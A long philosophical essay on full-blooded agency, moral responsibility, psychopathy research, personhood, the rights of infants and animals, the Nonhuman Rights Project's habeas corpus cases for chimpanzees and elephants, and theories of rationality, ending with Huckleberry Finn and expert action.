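Angela Smith replied in 2012 that there is only one kind of responsibility, and that answerability is at its core. In her view, to be responsible for something is to be connected to it in a way that makes it intelligible, in principle, to demand a justification. She had already argued that people are responsible in this sense for many things they never choose, such as forgetting a close friend's birthday, because what people notice and remember reflects what they think is important. Smith can also say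 that the mother is responsible for her love, since it may embody a judgement that her son still matters, even though that judgement conflicts with her considered opinion.

For Smith, accountability then depends on further facts about how someone should respond. If Ruth breaks a promise to her sister, the sister may reproach her, but a stranger may not, and a cousin who breaks every promise he makes is in a poor position to do so. Ruth's relation to the broken promise is the same in all three cases, so the differences can come from who is responding, as Smith claims, and don't require different kinds of responsibility.

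Smith's view works well for broken promises, and it fits Ferrero's claim that accountability to rational justification is the basis of ethical responsibility. It seems less convincing about the mother, because Smith has to treat every deep attachment as a sort of judgement, even when the person denies making it and no argument would change it. Shoemaker's division also allows for someone who can explain what he did but cannot see why another person's suffering should have stopped him.

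### Psychopathy

Philosophers often take people with psychopathy as examples of this, since they supposedly reason well about their own interests but cannot recognize moral reasons. If that were true, they would be much like the Tony who cannot see anyone's pain as a reason.

Researchers usually assess psychopathy using a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. An assessor uses an interview and official records to score twenty items, including shallow emotions, lack of remorse, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a varied criminal history. A high score therefore partly reflects what someone has done, and does not directly measure what they can understand.

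In 1995 James Blair tested ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders in British secure hospitals on a task from developmental psychology. Participants judge whether an act such as hitting another child, or talking in class, would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Young children typically say that hitting would still be wrong and talking would not. The psychopathic offenders failed to draw this distinction, judging both kinds of act wrong even when permitted. Blair had expected them to treat hitting as a mere breach of rules, and he suspected that they were trying to look reformed.

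Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the task to deal with this problem. They told 109 imprisoned offenders how many of the listed acts ordinary people consider wrong even where no rule forbids them, so that calling everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, though his IQ and some components of the score did. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld (2018) pooled studies of psychopathy and moral judgement and found only small associations between the two.

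Someone who can sort acts correctly may still not recognise the reasons for doing or avoiding them. A colour-blind driver knows that he must stop when the top light is on, though he does not see red as others do. An offender might likewise know which acts people condemn without seeing why a victim's pain should matter to him. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) studied something closer to this ability by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting each other. The offenders showed weaker activity in brain regions that are active when people experience such contact themselves. But when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller. Brain activity is only an indirect sign of empathy, but the result fits better with the offenders having the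 ability and seldom using it than with their lacking it.

The theories have different implications for an offender's responsibility. An offender who recognises some moral reasons, and sometimes acts on a reason, could satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's original conditions. For Smith, he is answerable if his conduct expresses the judgement that other people's pain doesn't matter. Shoemaker's division allows him to be answerable without being accountable, which is roughly Shoemaker's own verdict. Strawson's phrase "moral idiot" suggests an exemption, but the evidence does not show that people with high scores are generally incapable of recognising moral reasons. Some may be incapable, but a court or a philosopher would need evidence about the individual's abilities beyond the diagnosis to establish this.

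### Capacity or status?

All of this assumes that others hold people responsible because of abilities those people already have. Another tradition reverses at least part of this order. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that saying "He did it" is mainly a way to ascribe responsibility, much as a judge gives a verdict, rather than to describe what happened. Robert Pippin, interpreting Hegel, compares being an agent to being a citizen or a professor, which nobody can be unless others recognise them as one.

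Peter Geach objected to Hart's version in 1960. He pointed out that people can say "If he hit her, she will leave him" without holding anyone responsible for anything, yet "he hit her" means the same there as it does in an accusation. Hart later withdrew his claim.

Strawson gives the status view better support. He starts with people who already live among attitudes like resentment, rather than asking which abilities justify those attitudes, and says that the framework as a whole neither needs nor permits an outside justification. McGeer (2014) emphasises the importance he gives to everyday practices of holding one another responsible, and calls this his pragmatism.

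These practices also help create the abilities they seem to presuppose. Parents ask a three-year-old why he hit his sister long before he can give much of an answer. By treating him as slightly more able to answer than he is, they teach him what an answer looks like. Similarly, Fischer and Ravizza hold that a mechanism is an agent's own only if she has come to see herself as a fair target of other people's reactive attitudes, which a child normally learns by being the target of such attitudes.

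People can be mistaken about who is responsible, so being responsible can't be only a matter of how others treat you. Courts in medieval Europe tried pigs for killing children, but the trials did not make the pigs answerable. Slave-owning societies denied enslaved people the standing to make contracts or testify against their owners, often while punishing them as criminals. Enslaved people could give reasons and respond to them all along, and that was part of what made their treatment unjust. A status theorist can say that these societies wrongly withheld a status, but to explain why that was wrong, she will probably have to mention what enslaved people could do.

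The status view is more convincing about particular acts, such as making a contract. A woman whose word has no legal force may understand a contract perfectly and still be unable to make one. Communities also have to decide how much ability is enough for responsibility. The age of criminal responsibility is ten in England and Wales but fourteen in Germany, and this gap is unlikely to reflect a difference in the children's abilities. So abilities limit whom others can sensibly hold responsible, and social practice settles some of the details within those limits.

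In "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009), Andrea Westlund argues that a person governs herself only if she is disposed to answer for her commitments when others question them. She contrasts such a person with a deferential wife who always adopts her husband's wishes as her own. When asked why, the wife can only repeat what he wants, or fails to see that the question is addressed to her. She may endorse her desires wholeheartedly, and so satisfy Frankfurt's account, but in Westlund's view she does not govern herself.

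Westlund allows that people can be autonomous without living independently. Another woman may choose a very traditional marriage, listen to her friends' objections and tell them why she thinks they are wrong. She is autonomous on this account, however bad her reasons seem to her friends. Other relational accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, hold that people can prevent someone from governing herself by destroying her self-respect or her trust in her own judgement. On those accounts, good relationships are a condition for developing or keeping autonomy, whereas for Westlund a certain openness towards others is part of autonomy itself.

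Westlund argues that a hermit, or someone who refuses to discuss her marriage with anyone, can still be autonomous, because autonomy requires only a disposition to answer to others, and people need not satisfy every questioner. A woman can tell an intrusive stranger to mind his own business and still be ready to answer a friend. A hermit has the disposition if he would take an objection seriously when he met one. But the more Westlund allows people to answer only to themselves, the closer her account comes to requiring just critical reflection, with other people needed only for learning how to do it. The difference between the two requirements is clearer in the case of indoctrination. A man who has learned to deflect every doubt may reflect constantly and still fail to take seriously what anyone says against his views.

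### Why free will comes up here

A cat can be free in the sense that nobody has shut it in, and it can often do something other than what it does. Few people worry that the laws of nature might make this freedom an illusion. The worry becomes serious when someone has to justify what she did and may deserve blame if she cannot, because blaming her seems unfair unless she could have acted on the better reasons. This is why Ferrero thinks the traditional questions about free will are appropriate only for full-blooded agents.

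Determinism is roughly the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Strawson asks whether believing it would give us a reason to abandon resentment. He argues that determinism would not excuse every action, since it does not imply that everyone acts from ignorance or under pressure, and that it could not make everyone abnormal. He adds that we take the objective attitude to someone who is severely deranged because ordinary relationships with them are impossible, not because we have concluded that their behaviour is determined.

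Strawson's opponents can accept this description of our reasons but deny that it settles the matter. Perhaps we exempt deranged people because they lack some ability, and perhaps everyone lacks it if determinism is true. Strawson also replies that we could not give up these attitudes altogether, and that if we could choose, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose. This will seem irrelevant to someone who thinks blame is unfair unless people deserve it.

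The dispute is therefore about which ability blame requires. Fischer (1999), in *The Value of Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes guidance control from regulative control, which includes a real possibility of doing something else. Suppose a driver decides to turn right for her own reasons. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist would have intervened to make her decide this if she had been about to decide otherwise. The driver could not have decided differently, but she guided the car herself, and Fischer thinks this is enough for responsibility.

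## Is full-blooded agency needed for being a person?

Suppose the driver who turned right has her four-month-old daughter in the back seat. The driver owes it to cyclists to look out for them, and she is to blame if she hits one because she was reading a message. Her daughter owes nobody anything, but most people think she has a right not to be left in a hot car, and that anyone who left her there would wrong her as well as her parents.

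This is hard to reconcile with the fifth item on Ferrero's list, that only full-blooded agents can be "genuine and full bearers" of duties and rights, and so persons in morality or law. A baby cannot plan, give reasons or answer for what she does. Read strictly, the claim implies that she is not yet a person and that her rights are in some way less than genuine.

On a milder reading, a "full bearer" is someone who has the whole set of rights and duties. The baby is then not a full bearer, but the rights she does have may be as genuine as anyone's. Ferrero's wording fits either reading, and he leaves open how we should think about human beings who lack the usual combination of capacities.

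### Persons in Locke, Kant and Dennett

The link between persons and a demanding kind of agency owes much to Locke. In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he defined a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection, which can regard itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. He called "person" a forensic term because we use it to assign actions to people and judge them for what they did. The term therefore applies only to intelligent agents who are "capable of a law". Locke thought that if a prince's consciousness, with all its memories, moved into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done.

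Locke wanted to know who should answer for a past action, in court or on Judgement Day. His definition of a person suits that purpose, but it doesn't settle who can be a victim. A court trying a man for leaving a baby in a hot car may have to ask whether he is a person in Locke's sense, but it doesn't need to ask this about the baby.

Immanuel Kant held that the same rational nature that lets someone bear duties also gives her a worth that others must respect. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he divided beings into persons, who are rational and whom we must treat as ends in themselves, and things, which have only relative worth as means. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that a person is a subject whose actions we can impute to him. Animals are things on this division. Kant condemned cruelty to them, but his reason was that it dulls a person's sympathy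 and so violates that person's duty to himself.

Kant held that we can have direct duties only to beings that can have duties themselves. Yet he also wrote that children are persons with a right to their parents' care, because their parents brought them into the world without their consent. A newborn's present abilities cannot justify this claim.

In "Conditions of Personhood" (1976), Daniel Dennett collected six conditions from the philosophical tradition:

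1. Persons are rational.
2. They are beings to whom we ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states.
3. Whether something counts as a person depends in some way on the attitude others take towards it.
4. It must be able to take that attitude towards others in return.
5. It must be able to communicate in language.
6. It must be conscious in some special way, which philosophers usually call self-consciousness.

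A dog can meet the first three of Dennett's conditions for being a person, in his undemanding sense of them, because we can predict what it will do by treating it as a rational creature with beliefs and desires. The fourth condition requires it to treat others that way too. For the sixth, Dennett drew on Anscombe's question "Why?" and on Frankfurt's idea that persons care which of their desires move them.

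Dennett distinguished a metaphysical notion of a person, roughly an intelligent, conscious and feeling agent, from a moral notion, roughly an accountable being with both rights and responsibilities. He argued that all six conditions are necessary for being a person in the moral sense, but he doubted that any list could be sufficient, because calling someone a person is partly a judgement about how far they live up to an ideal. He also observed, correctly, that we deny infants at least some crucial elements of personhood. But because his moral notion combines rights with responsibilities, it makes persons accountable by definition and leaves open whether a being with no responsibilities can have rights.

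### Can someone have rights without duties?

Philosophers call a being that can owe something morally a moral agent, and a being to whom something is owed a moral patient. The driver is both, but her baby is only a patient. A defender of the strict reading of Ferrero could say that we owe our duties concerning the baby to others, such as her parents, much as Kant thought our duties concerning animals are really duties to ourselves. This seems wrong for an abandoned baby whom nobody wants, because if a stranger hurts her, the person he has wronged is surely the baby.

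Someone who is exempt from blame can still be wronged. When we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards a severely deranged man, we stop resenting him and expecting an apology, but a nurse who steals his money still wrongs him.

Whether the baby has a right depends partly on what a right is. On the will theory, which Hart defended, someone with a right controls another person's duty. If your neighbour owes you €50, you can demand the money or cancel the debt. The baby cannot release anyone from a duty, so on a strict version of this theory she has no rights, although adults have many duties to look after her. On the interest theory, which Joseph Raz defended, someone has a right when some interest of hers is a sufficient reason to hold others to a duty. The baby's interest in not overheating is easily sufficient, so on this theory she has a right.

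Neil MacCormick argued in 1976 that children are a test case for theories of rights. He rejected the will theory, which treats rights as a form of control, because he thought it clearer that a small child has a right to care than that the theory is true. The will theory also fits some adult rights badly. In most legal systems a woman cannot release anyone from the duty not to enslave her, but it would be odd to conclude that she has no right against enslavement. A will theorist can let a guardian exercise control for the child, but then the child doesn't need to be an agent to have rights, and the theory no longer supports Ferrero's strict claim.

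### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Many people with cognitive disabilities make plans, keep promises and explain themselves. The difficult cases for Ferrero are infants and people with disabilities so profound that they may never do any of these things.

A defender of the strict claim can appeal to potential, since a healthy baby will probably become a full-blooded agent. But the potential to acquire a status doesn't normally give someone the rights that go with it. Joel Feinberg pointed out that Jimmy Carter was a potential president at six, and that this gave him no authority over the army. Potential may still give us a reason to protect the baby, as it gives a teacher a reason to encourage a gifted pupil. But the argument doesn't cover a baby with a fatal illness or an adult with a permanent disability, and it also applies to embryos, which some people who make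 it don't want.

Carl Cohen argued in 1986 that human beings have rights because they belong to a kind whose members can make moral claims on one another, so nobody has to pass a test of ability as an individual. This view gives rights to the dying baby and the disabled adult, but it makes one individual's standing depend on what others can do. James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee who had learned to read and talk and wanted to attend university. Turning him away because other chimpanzees cannot read would be unfair, and Rachels concluded that we should judge individuals by their own characteristics. His example is convincing about university places, which depend on ability, but less convincing about basic protections, which we don't usually think people have to earn.

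Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has profound cognitive disabilities, objects to comparing people like Sesha with animals by listing their capacities. Sesha cannot speak, but she loves music and the people around her. Kittay thinks being human is more like belonging to a family than sharing a set of features, and that Sesha's place among other people is part of what gives her moral standing. Kittay's view describes well how most of us treat people with severe disabilities, but it also has to explain why a person without family or carers would be owed just as much. Her answer, that everyone is some mother's child, returns to something close to basing moral standing on membership of a kind.

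One can also deny that moral patients need any connection with agency, and hold that the baby has rights because her life can go well or badly for her. Korsgaard defends a Kantian version of this view in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). When a woman looks for food, she treats what is good for her as worth having. Korsgaard argues that she values it as a creature for whom things can be good or bad, and that this commits her to treating the good of other animals as mattering too, since they are also such creatures. Only rational beings, however, can make laws and be bound by them. A more orthodox Kantian could reply that the woman's food is worth pursuing only because she, a rational being, has chosen to pursue it. But then it is hard to see why her hunger mattered when she was a baby.

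Basing a newborn's rights on her capacity to enjoy and suffer, rather than on agency, raises its own problem, because some animals have that capacity to at least the same degree. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan holds that we owe respect to beings with capacities like those of normal adults, and that for other beings the wrongness of killing depends on their interests. A newborn has only weak psychological links with her own future, so on his account killing her is less seriously wrong than killing an adult. McMahan admits that he finds this implication troubling. Those who reject it can still use her capacity to enjoy and suffer to explain why she has rights, but they will need to appeal to the kind of being she is, her potential or her relationships to explain how strong those rights are.

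### Active and passive persons in law

Lawyers traditionally define a legal person as a holder of rights, duties or both. Visa Kurki argues in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019) that this definition misclassifies many beings. Slave-owning states classed enslaved people as property but punished them for crimes, and so imposed legal duties on them. Modern cruelty laws arguably give rights to dogs, but few lawyers would call a dog a legal person. Kurki instead treats legal personhood as a bundle of passive and active legal positions.

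The passive positions include protection of one's life, liberty and body, the ability to own property, and not being someone else's property. The active ones include making contracts for oneself and being liable for crimes and other wrongs. A newborn is a passive legal person, and a normal adult is both passive and active. Ferrero's claim is plausible for human beings if it concerns active legal personhood, but it is false of legal personhood in general, since babies are legal persons everywhere that human rights law applies.

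Corporations complicate even the part about duties. A company whose only business is to own one flat may have no employees and nothing resembling a plan, yet it can sue its tenant and owes tax. Its duties depend on a director who can read a tax demand and pay it, not on whether larger organisations are agents in their own right. A baby who inherits the flat can owe tax in much the same way, with an adult paying it from the baby's money.

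New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 recognises the Whanganui River as a living whole from the mountains to the sea and gives it the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person. The Act settled a claim that the Māori people of the river had pursued since the nineteenth century. Two people act and speak for the river, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in it and one by the government.

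This arrangement can work without anyone thinking that the river understands its duties. It is less clear that the river really holds the rights. On an interest theory, a river is a worse candidate for holding rights than a baby or an elephant, because nothing seems to be good or bad from its point of view. Kurki has raised doubts of this kind about the rights of nature. One could describe the Act as setting up something like a company whose purpose is the river's health, but many Whanganui Māori would reject this description because they regard the river as an ancestor.

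### Tommy the chimpanzee

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation, has tried to use habeas corpus to secure legal rights for some animals. Habeas corpus lets someone in custody, or another person acting for them, make the custodian justify the detention to a court. In 2013 the organisation petitioned on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville, New York. It submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are self-aware and direct their own lives, and it did not allege that the owners had broken any law.

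Five judges of the Appellate Division's Third Department, an intermediate court, unanimously rejected the petition in December 2014. Writing for the court in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, Peters (2014) accepted that the lack of precedent didn't decide the matter, because courts had extended habeas corpus before. The deciding reason was that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held accountable for what they do. She relied on the idea of a social contract, in which society grants people rights in return for their accepting responsibilities, and on a legal dictionary that quoted the jurist John Salmond, who defined a person as a being capable of "rights and duties". In her view, corporations qualified because they have duties too.

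The Nonhuman Rights Project later found that Salmond had written "rights or duties", and the dictionary's editor agreed to correct the quotation. In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Tommy's lawyer, Wise, called the decision unprecedented in making the capacity for any legal right depend on an ability to bear duties.

In a footnote, Peters conceded that some human beings are less able than others to bear duties, but replied that human beings collectively have this ability and that her decision took no rights away from any of them. This is Cohen's argument from kinds, and it is hard to reconcile with the social contract. If people get rights in exchange for accepting responsibilities, a baby has made no such exchange, and it is unclear how other human beings could have made it for her.

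### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years when her case reached New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted the court to move her to a sanctuary. It argued that she could hold a right to liberty even if she could not take on duties. The court ruled five to two against the group on 14 June 2022.

Chief Judge DiFiore, in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, gave less weight to duties than Peters had. She argued mainly that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence or autonomy could not entitle it to that protection. She added that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to assume duties, which animals lack both individually and collectively. Corporations, she wrote, do bear duties, and in any case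 they have no right to habeas corpus because they cannot be imprisoned. She also worried about the consequences for farming, medical research and pet ownership, and thought any change should come from the legislature.

Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, argued that the point about duties rests on a confusion between being able to confer rights and being able to hold them. He argued that we can confer rights on elephants even though they cannot confer rights on us. He used the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis, in which one party's right corresponds to another party's duty. If you have a right that I stay off your land, I have a duty to stay off it, but your right doesn't imply that you have any duties yourself. Wilson cited a federal law that forbids people to capture or kill bald eagles, which he took to give eagles a right against capture.

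The eagle example proves less than Wilson wanted, because we could owe that duty to the public, which has an interest in keeping eagles alive. His other examples, young children and profoundly disabled adults, are much harder to dismiss. He quoted Judge Eugene Fahey, who wrote in 2018 that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant or for a parent with dementia.

Wilson also pointed out that courts had used the writ to free enslaved people while the law still classed them as property. He and his fellow dissenter, Judge Jenny Rivera, stressed that they were not equating those people with elephants, but DiFiore called the comparison "odious". Wilson thought a lower court should weigh Happy's interest in liberty against the zoo's interest in keeping her, but Rivera would have ordered the transfer at once because she held that any autonomous animal has a right not to live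 in unjust captivity.

Rivera accused the majority of arguing in a circle, since it gave humans the right because they are human without explaining why being human matters. Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) likewise found the reasoning "largely circular". It is circular as a moral argument, but DiFiore also made a better, practical argument that neither dissent gave judges a usable test for deciding about dolphins, dogs or pigs. A court might reasonably prefer a clear line to a fair one that it could not apply. But this argument is about what judges can apply, and it doesn't depend on whether elephants can keep promises.

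### Later rulings

American courts have continued to refuse these petitions, but they now rely less on duties. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously held that five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo could not use the state's habeas corpus law, because an elephant is not a person under that law. The Michigan Supreme Court turned down a case about captive chimpanzees. Coleman (2026), in *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees*, reports that Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it in light of the scientific evidence about chimpanzees.

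On 5 October 2026 a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a petition for five elephants owned by the Pittsburgh zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) adopted the trial judge's reasoning. Pennsylvania's rules for interpreting statutes define "person" to include corporations, partnerships, trusts and natural persons, and the trial judge took "natural person" to mean a human being. Neither judge discussed whether elephants can bear duties. The main thing Kunselman added was the sentence "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ". Chattels are movable property, and the Great Writ is habeas corpus. If Wilson was right about enslaved people, that sentence is historically inaccurate. The decision does not bind later courts.

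Hawaii's highest court has yet to rule on a petition for two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, Mari and Vaigai. At the hearing in November 2026, Justice Sabrina McKenna worried that granting the petition would bring a flood of petitions for other species, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă* reports that Justice Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien in human captivity could seek habeas corpus.

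His question separates two possible grounds for a right to liberty that are easy to confuse, having a capacity for duties and being human. An alien who could argue with its captors and keep its word would meet only the first, and a human baby would meet only the second. Most people would want to release both, which suggests that neither is necessary for a right to liberty.

### A narrower claim

Ferrero's claim holds only for duties. Someone can owe a duty in her own person, so that breaking it is a wrong she can answer for, only if she can see the duty as a reason and act on it. The baby and the elephant cannot do this. If the tax on the baby's inherited flat goes unpaid, the adult who should have paid it is at fault.

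Even this does not clearly require everything on Ferrero's list. A seven-year-old can owe her brother an apology for breaking his kite, though she could not plan a career and has never questioned her ends. She has duties, though fewer than an adult does, and people will forgive her more easily if she neglects them.

Agency also matters for certain rights. Hohfeld distinguished claims on others from powers, which are abilities to change someone's legal position, as people do when they sell a house or make a will. An adult can consent to surgery, get married and release a friend from a promise. A guardian can consent to surgery for a baby, but nobody can marry for her. So a full-blooded agent has rights that a baby lacks or cannot yet use. It makes sense to call the agent a fuller bearer of rights, as long as this doesn't imply that the baby has a lesser right not to be hurt.

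Whether to call the baby a person is then partly a choice of words. If we follow Locke and keep "person" for those who can answer for their actions, we must accept that beings who are not persons can have rights. We could instead call every bearer of full moral standing a person, and accept that some persons have no duties. We go wrong only if we combine Locke's demanding definition with Kant's assumption that whatever is not a person is a thing, because the baby would then count as a thing.

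Ferrero also describes full-blooded agency as "the ground of the possibility" of having duties and rights, and Hohfeld's analysis supports a version of this claim. A right against harm is a right against someone who has a duty not to cause it. A lion that kills an elephant calf harms the calf but violates no right, because the lion has no duty to leave the calf alone. If no creature could bear duties, no creature would have rights of this kind. The calf can have a right against a poacher because the poacher is an agent, whatever the calf's own abilities.

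## Do the criteria have to occur together?

Some of the nine features appeared years before others in the seven-year-old who owes her brother an apology for his kite. Ferrero nevertheless thinks that the features belong together and that critical reflection, the last on his list, plays a part in all of them.

Critical reflection has a basic level, at which people can state and understand their goals and reasons, and a higher level, at which they can question any feature of their own agency, as philosophers of agency do. The child has the basic capacity and little of the higher one. Ferrero doesn't expect every adult to develop the higher level very far either, and says in a closing note that not every full-blooded agent becomes a philosopher of agency.

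### How much does reflection hold together?

Some of the criteria plausibly occur together because they clearly all depend on the basic capacity. Nobody can offer a reason on request without grasping what a reason is, and blame, owing duties and the worry about free will depend on that grasp too.

Planning depends less on reflection. Ruth needs many concepts, such as those of a fee and a month, to plan her trip to Bologna, but Bratman can explain what her intention does without saying that she understands what a reason is. In principle, a creature could settle on a course of action, fill in the details and rule out conflicting options without being able to defend any of these choices, though reflection would make it a better planner.

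Whether self-knowledge can occur without the other criteria depends on the theory of self-knowledge. According to Moran, Ruth can know what she intends by considering what to do, so she needs to be able to weigh reasons. According to Schwenkler, Vashti knows that she is cracking an egg largely because she is guiding her hand, which seems to require much less. On Frankfurt's account, identification requires a person to have wishes about her own desires, and a child who can explain why she broke a kite may have few such wishes.

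Reflection probably depends on the social features more than they depend on it. Children learn to reflect partly because adults keep asking them why they did things. So Ferrero's claim holds for every feature only because it is so loose. To show that the features must occur together, he would need a stronger claim about how reason affects the rest of the mind.

### Powers added or powers transformed

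On the additive view, human agency is a simpler kind of agency with extra powers added. People perceive, want things and move much as other animals do, but they can also reflect on what they perceive, want and do, and sometimes overrule it. On the transformative view, the ability to reason changes the powers it works with, so human perception and desire differ in kind from a dog's.

Suppose a woman reading a newspaper eats a slice of bread without thinking about it, while her dog eats a crust under the table. An additive theorist can say that hunger and the sight of food lead both to eat in the same way, and that the woman isn't using her additional power to reflect. A transformative theorist says that she is already using her reason when she eats. If someone asked why she was eating, she would say she was hungry, and if she remembered that she had to fast for a blood test, she would put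 the bread down. Both theorists can accept these facts, but they disagree about whether a separate power would have interrupted her eating or her hunger was responsive to reasons from the start.

Matthew Boyle argues in *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012) that the additive view inherits two problems from René Descartes's division of mind from body. The Interaction Problem is to explain how reason could work with powers that are independent of it. When the woman sees rain on the window, she has a reason to believe that it is raining. But if seeing is intrinsically independent of reasons, it is unclear how what she sees could support her belief rather than just cause it. The Unity Problem is to explain why she is entitled to say "I am hungry". If her reason only regulates an animal's appetites, "It is hungry" would seem just as apt.

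Additive theorists can fairly reply to the Unity Problem that someone who hides biscuits from herself treats her appetite much as an owner treats a greedy dog, yet still calls the appetite her own. The Interaction Problem is harder to answer, because if rain merely triggered a belief in her, she would not hold that belief for a reason.

Eric Marcus, in *Rational Agency*, explains how a transformative view would tie several features together. His example is a poker player who calls a large bet because she thinks her opponent is bluffing:

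1. To ask herself whether to call, she needs the concepts of belief and action, and some idea of what it is for a consideration to support either.
2. When she calls because he is bluffing, her judgement that the bluff makes calling the thing to do does not set off some further process that moves her. Her calling for that reason consists in her making the judgement.
3. She therefore knows what she is doing and why in the way she knows her own judgements, without observing herself.

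If Marcus is right, nobody could act for reasons in this sense without also having practical knowledge and the basic capacity for reflection. But he admits that the second step is controversial. Whether one thing causes another doesn't normally depend on what anybody thinks about it. He also lists self-deception, implicit bias and action against one's own judgement as threats to the view. The case of the man who ended a friendship out of a resentment he hadn't noticed is one such threat, since he didn't judge that his grievances justified his tone.

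Marcus thinks the greatest challenge is to explain animals. A dog that runs downstairs because its owner called seems to act on a thought. A critic argued in a talk titled *Transformative Theories of Rationality* that other animals either perceive in precisely the sense we do or do not perceive at all. Marcus wants to treat human and animal thought as two species of one genus, but concedes that nobody has yet worked out the details. Until someone does, the transformative view gives a reason to expect the features to occur together, but does not prove that they do.

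### Four pictures of agency

Ferrero describes four general pictures that guide the questions philosophers ask about agency, often without them noticing. He doesn't think anyone's theory fits neatly into just one. Ruth's choice between two equally attractive language courses looks different in each.

The picture of agency as creation emphasizes that nothing made Ruth pick Bologna. On this view, an agent brings something new into the world, and we cannot trace her action back any further than to her. Supporters most fear captivity, and some may even admire choices that defy reason. The picture does not require a living body, so a being without a metabolism, such as an angel or a robot, could be an agent. But the power to create has no internal structure to examine, so it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether such a being had it.

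Agency as self-constitution is modeled on organisms, which act to stay alive, and the corresponding fear is death. An action belongs to the whole animal because the whole animal maintains itself. A stomach cannot survive alone, so it has agency only in a derivative sense, if at all. If we read this picture biologically, it may exclude robots, which have no metabolism, and immortal beings, which face no threat to their existence. Ferrero also considers a broader reading, on which a rational subject maintains itself by resisting inconsistency, as an organism does by resisting decay. On this reading, Ruth maintains a coherent life by settling where to spend June. This leaves open whether something without a metabolism could have such a life.

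The standard theory is one version of the view that agency is psychological causality. On this view, Ruth's desires, beliefs and intention cause her to enrol and make sense of her enrolling. Ferrero thinks the view can easily allow for machine agents that do not maintain themselves, as long as their psychology is complex enough. It has more trouble explaining why a collection of mental states adds up to one agent, which is the disappearing agent objection again.

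If agency is responsiveness to reasons, Ruth exercises it mainly in making up her mind. Ferrero contrasts authorship with authority. On this view, Ruth is the source of her conduct because she endorses it, not just because she starts it. This explains how people can be active in forming beliefs, but it fits her choice of Bologna poorly, since her reasons favoured both courses equally. Having a metabolism seems irrelevant here too. A being would qualify if it could settle its attitudes on the basis of what it took to be reasons, though it is left largely unclear which physical things could do that.

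Each picture makes different items on the list central. Free will matters most for creation, and unity matters most for self-constitution. Planning fits easily into psychological causality, and answering for reasons fits easily into the last picture. Ferrero thinks it is too early to say whether anyone can reconcile the pictures. Explaining all of full-blooded agency with one picture would require deriving the other features from the ones it starts with, and in each picture some of them are hard to derive.

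### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes what adults have taught him, that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in and paddles off to do it. Two armed men hunting runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot. He says the man is white, and lets them believe there is smallpox on board so that they keep away. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

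Nomy Arpaly discusses the case in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Weak-willed people usually act badly when they go against their judgement, but Huck's judgement is bad, and he acts well in going against it. Arpaly denies that this is luck. Huck has spent enough time with Jim to see him as someone with hopes and fears like his own, and he responds to this although he never concludes that Jim has a claim on him. She thinks he deserves praise for it.

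If Arpaly is right, someone can respond to a moral reason while his own reflection opposes what he does. Huck's case is also a problem for Watson, who locates a person's standpoint in her judgements about what is worth doing. By that test, Huck's reluctance to betray Jim is as alien to him as the unwilling addict's craving is to her, but it seems to be the best thing about him.

One could reply that Huck merely has a soft heart. Kant thought that helping someone out of sympathy has no moral worth, and Paulina Sliwa argued in 2016 that an action has moral worth only if the agent knows it is right. This reply would be convincing if Huck pitied people indiscriminately, but on Arpaly's reading he responds to something morally important about Jim.

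A better reply is to grant that Huck deserves praise and ask what made his response possible. As Huck paddles away, Jim calls out that he is the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. This weakens Huck's resolve, which it could do only because Huck understands promises. A dog might defend Jim out of attachment, but it couldn't be ashamed to break a promise. So Huck's basic critical capacity contributes to what he does, even though he concludes that he should do otherwise. This reply helps Ferrero more than Marcus, whose view requires Huck to judge that lying is the thing to do.

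### Acting without deliberating

Most of what people do involves no deliberation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts at their best simply respond to the situation in front of them. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a test with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Playing at five seconds a move, Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second.

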